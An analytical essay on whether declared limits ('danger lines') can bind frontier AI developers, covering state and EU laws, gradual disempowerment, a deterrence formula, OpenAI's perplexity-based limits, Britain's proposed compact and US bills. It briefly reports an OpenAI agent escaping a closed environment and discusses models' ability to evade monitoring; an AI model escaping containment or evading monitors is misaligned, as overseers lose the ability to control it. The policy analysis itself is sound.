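California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. A developer can still weaken its limits if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Ministers can likewise escape the UK's Climate Change Act only by changing it openly, but unlike a developer, they need Parliament's vote.

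New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to stop a valuable release. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Auditors could make it harder for a developer to misreport its compliance, but they won't choose its thresholds.

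The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer may exceed that threshold, but it must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that lets them define which risks are acceptable. The European Commission has stronger powers than the American states, because it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers come closest to an enforceable danger line, but the Commission would have to decide case by case where the line is.

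Developers have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the California and EU rules, but its main policy is still the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Separate documents make sense because the laws use their own definitions, but they may leave a company's most ambitious promises in the document that regulators can't enforce. Companies that can be penalized for breaking a framework also have a reason to promise less in it, as they do with climate targets.

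Governments may also act without a published limit. According to the newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. If that account is right, a government order, rather than the company's own framework, caused the longest interruption to either company's sales that year.

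On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models, which would go further than any of the statutes. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The judges in the Shell case accepted that the company had a general duty to cut its emissions but couldn't set a percentage. A California judge who accepted the nonprofits' argument would face a similar problem, because neither the state's laws nor the companies' warnings specify how capable a model may be.

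## Whether a declared line for loss of human control to AI would bind

The limits that developers have declared mostly concern what a single model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But people could lose control without any model passing such a limit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which companies, governments and individuals hand one task after another to AI, each for sensible reasons, until people can no longer command resources or influence events.

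Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need people in order to run. Workers earn about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need people to staff their security forces. If AI did most of this work, those in charge would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens.

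Fixing the problem in one place can make it worse in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then rely for income on a state that no longer needed them. Living standards might rise throughout, making their loss of influence easy to miss.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption weakens them as forecasts, but it matters less here because nobody would need a danger line if AI stopped improving.

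### What a line could measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. They leave open where the thresholds lie and how to tell AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence.

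Income looks like the easiest of these to measure because statisticians already publish labour's share of GDP, though that share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody records AI's share separately. Decisions are closer to what people worry about, but someone has to choose which ones count. For example, a company's AI might make ten thousand purchasing decisions a day, while its directors decide once a year whether to keep using it.

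None of these measures shows whether people could take back control. An airline that lets AI set all its fares but keeps its pricing staff could switch the system off tomorrow. Ten years later, with the staff gone, it might not be able to, even though AI would be setting the same share of fares. Regulators could test this more directly by requiring important organisations to operate for a day without AI.

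Anthropic's figures show how much depends on the definition, even within one company that wants to know the answer. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People supervised the work, so they may still have been able to stop it even where AI "led".

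Other measures vary widely. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% by April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. Yet in August the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

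If a law had drawn the line at 50%, Anthropic would have been far past it on code and well short of it on research leadership. Whether it had crossed the line on decisions would depend on which decisions counted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, found that users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for users with more expertise. A rising share of work done by AI can therefore be a sign that people know exactly what they want, rather than that they are losing control.

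### Three views of what a line would do

Some people expect any such line to fail under competition. Kulveit and colleagues think that a company with strict human oversight would probably lose business to one without it, and that limits on AI's influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries adopted limits, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least control.

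Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, has less sympathy for developers who cite competition as a reason not to slow down. He writes of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Altman could slow OpenAI down, but his rivals might carry on. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a developer can pause briefly despite competition, but nobody has yet tried a long pause.

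Others think a line would help by giving developers a common reference. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a shared measure of progress and published OpenAI's own scores, although competitors could use them to see where the company stands. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's scores in return. Developers rarely share such data, so the proposal had already changed what one rival disclosed. However, a developer gives up much less by disclosing scores than by holding back a model. A line could also give judges a number to use, as the IPCC's range did in the Urgenda case.

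On the third view, a line binds only with verification and penalties. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause that outsiders can verify, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The developers' employees acknowledged in their July statement that the necessary tools don't exist yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki among the signatories, so people who would have to obey a line accept this point. The main difficulty is time, because if verification takes years to build and AI advances in months, an unverified line may be the only one available when it is needed.

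### When a developer would hold back

A simple condition helps to compare these views. A developer that considers only its own interests holds back from crossing a line when:

B < s × q × D + p × F

B is what the developer gains by crossing the line. D is the total harm if things go wrong, s is the developer's share of that harm, and q is how much its crossing raises the chance of that harm. Someone detects the crossing with probability p, and the penalty is F.

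In an invented example with arbitrary units, a developer would gain 10 by crossing the line. Crossing would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a harm of 1,000, of which the developer would bear 1%. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2, less than its gain, so it crosses. The expected loss to the world is 200, twenty times the gain. Even if crossing made the harm certain, the developer's share would be 10, equal to its gain.

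With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 10. This brings the total cost to 12, so the developer holds back. A declaration alone changes neither the chance of detection nor the penalty, but it may make both easier to establish, because inspectors know what to look for and a court knows what counts as a breach.

This mostly supports the third view, but competition matters too. If rivals have already crossed the line, one more crossing might add only 2 percentage points to the danger, reducing the developer's expected loss from 2 to 0.2. That hardly changes the result, since the loss was already small. Competition probably has a larger effect through B, the gain from crossing. If holding back means losing customers and staff to a rival, B might be 30 instead of 10, and the same penalty would no longer be enough to deter the developer.

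The condition is less favourable to a common reference, but it assumes developers are entirely selfish. If a developer's leaders gave other people's losses 5% of the weight they give their own, the expected loss they care about would rise from 2 to 11.9, and they would hold back without any penalty. A rival with the same values who thought the danger was a tenth as large would count a loss of only 1.2 and go ahead. A shared measure could therefore help if it got developers to agree on how dangerous a model was, though incidents may do this more effectively. In September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after one of its agents escaped a closed environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

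Governments have more reason than companies to respect a line, because they answer for more of the people who would be harmed. If each government counted harm in proportion to its share of world population, the expected loss in the example would be about 8 for the United States and 34 for China. The example's numbers are invented. A government that expected a military advantage might see a much larger gain from crossing the line.

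Gradual disempowerment is harder to limit through fear of the harm itself. A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI adds almost nothing to the danger, so q is near zero and only the penalty matters. But the bank's gain is also modest, so a modest cost could change its choice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI and using some of the proceeds to support human participation in important sectors. Like a carbon price, such a tax could work without agreement on where the danger begins.

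### Where the comparison with climate change holds

Five features largely determine whether a line would bind.

| | Climate change | Erosion of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 194 parties to Paris, though China alone emits about 30% | A few frontier developers, but countless organisations that adopt AI |
| Speed | Decades | Months for new capabilities, perhaps years for wider effects |
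| Measurability | Tonnes, with a global margin of error of about 9% | No agreed unit |
| Cost of restraint | Falling as clean energy gets cheaper | Likely to rise as AI becomes more useful |
| Who bears the harm | Everyone, unevenly and often much later | Everyone, possibly including today's decision-makers |

The main advantage of an AI danger line over climate policy is that there are few frontier developers. Inspectors could visit all of them, and each developer's decision noticeably affects the others. That advantage disappears if the line concerns the adoption of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a danger with no single responsible agent and no single defining event. Much of managing it would therefore have to happen where people use AI.

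The most worrying difference is that a developer may have to give up much more to respect a line next year than it does this year. Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentives to hand over control to grow as AI systems prove effective.

Because AI is developing quickly, the people who run AI companies may still be in charge when the consequences of their decisions arrive, unlike most of the leaders who announced net-zero targets. This gives them more reason to care about the harm.

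### OpenAI's capability limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress with Pachocki's metric, perplexity.

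A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower score is better, and a score of 0.7 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50%. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects new "transformative capabilities" at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they are much better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

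There may not be much time to agree on a line. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and have fallen by 0.156 a year since. A developer would take eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the older rate, but less than seven weeks at the newer one. The acceleration might be partly a measurement artefact, a concern that *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

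Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives the details:

- Perplexity covers only pretraining. It misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same score for predicting text, but o1 scored 142.5 on a broad index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, at 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.
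- Developers could game it. They could change their training in ways that worsen the score without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
- It would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Drawing on Anthropic's response, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods and would advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

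Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some quantitative support to the objection about reinforcement learning. Among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, capabilities improved about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the best closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and developers might put more effort into reinforcement learning once a cap ruled out the alternative. Halving the speed would still have a much larger effect than Anthropic's six-week delay is likely to have.

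In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws around the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining has since sped up again, so a limit on it would still constrain developers, but it would cover only part of what makes a model capable.

Scores from different companies also aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity. Suppose two models both give a word a 25% chance. One treats the word as a single token and scores 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a 50% chance, and scores 0.69, inside Pachocki's window. Measuring per character would remove this distortion, but developers would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI took its test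 text from its own code, so rivals can't simply repeat the test.

Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so Kaplan's first objection applies mainly to a limit based on perplexity alone. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capabilities once all its training is done, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to take, and Anthropic has already had to redefine its threshold for speeding up AI research.

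Nobody knows which score is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players with a clear common interest failed to cooperate under this kind of uncertainty. Developers could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on an arbitrary score and punishing anyone who passed it, because they would then know the limit even without knowing which score is dangerous.

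OpenAI's proposal doesn't go that far. Constantin notes that it specifies no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a breach. It therefore adds nothing to p × F in the condition. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a developer if somebody else judged the demonstration. Until someone does, each developer will decide for itself whether its safeguards justify continuing.

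### Britain's Manchester Compact

On the same day, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants to use that role to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

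Burnham's principle, like the 1992 climate convention's promise to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, sets no numerical limit, which makes it easy to endorse but difficult to apply. In a letter that Faisal quotes, the British government's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. No frontier developer can demonstrate control today if control requires that kind of assurance, but almost every developer will say that it already complies if control means only that a person can switch the model off.

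The compact's practical parts are more promising. Incident reports and independent checks would raise the chance of detecting a breach, if the checkers had access to the models companies use internally as well as those they sell. But detection doesn't deter anyone without a penalty, and G20 declarations aren't legally binding. In the invented example, if F is zero, the developer's cost stays at 2 even when detection is certain.

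Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It did the opposite with its Climate Change Act, which came seven years before the Paris Agreement. Seeking agreement first may make sense for AI, because most frontier developers are based elsewhere and a British law would have limited reach. But Britain could refuse market access to models that fail its checks, and it will set a weaker example if it asks others to accept rules it hasn't adopted. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) emphasises that the plan needs the United States and China.

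### US bills that would let the government block models

Bills in the US Congress come closer to supplying the penalty. Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei all called for regulation in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as the AI news publication Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

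Blocking a model takes away the developer's gain from releasing it, so F is about equal to B. In the invented example, the developer compares a gain of 10 with its own expected loss of 2 plus p × 10, so it holds back only if p, the chance of being blocked, is above 80%. An additional fine of 10 would lower that threshold to 40%.

The details of each bill therefore matter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would bring the chance of review close to 100%. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would find it harder to predict what the regulator would block. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

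Anthropic had circulated its own weaker bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under that bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be very hard to show for gradual disempowerment, in which no single model has to cause a catastrophe.

A rule about release also misses much of what developers gain from a new model. If the model speeds up AI research, a company benefits from using it internally even if it never sells access. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might notice this, but most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months. At the recent rate, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall by about 0.23 in that time, more than ten times the width of the window Pachocki wants developers to approach with care.

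None of the bills would bind a developer in China that doesn't sell to Americans, so US companies would have a strong argument for relaxing the rules whenever a Chinese rival got close. To answer that argument, the two governments would need a way to check each other's developers, and each would need something to withhold from the other if the checks failed.
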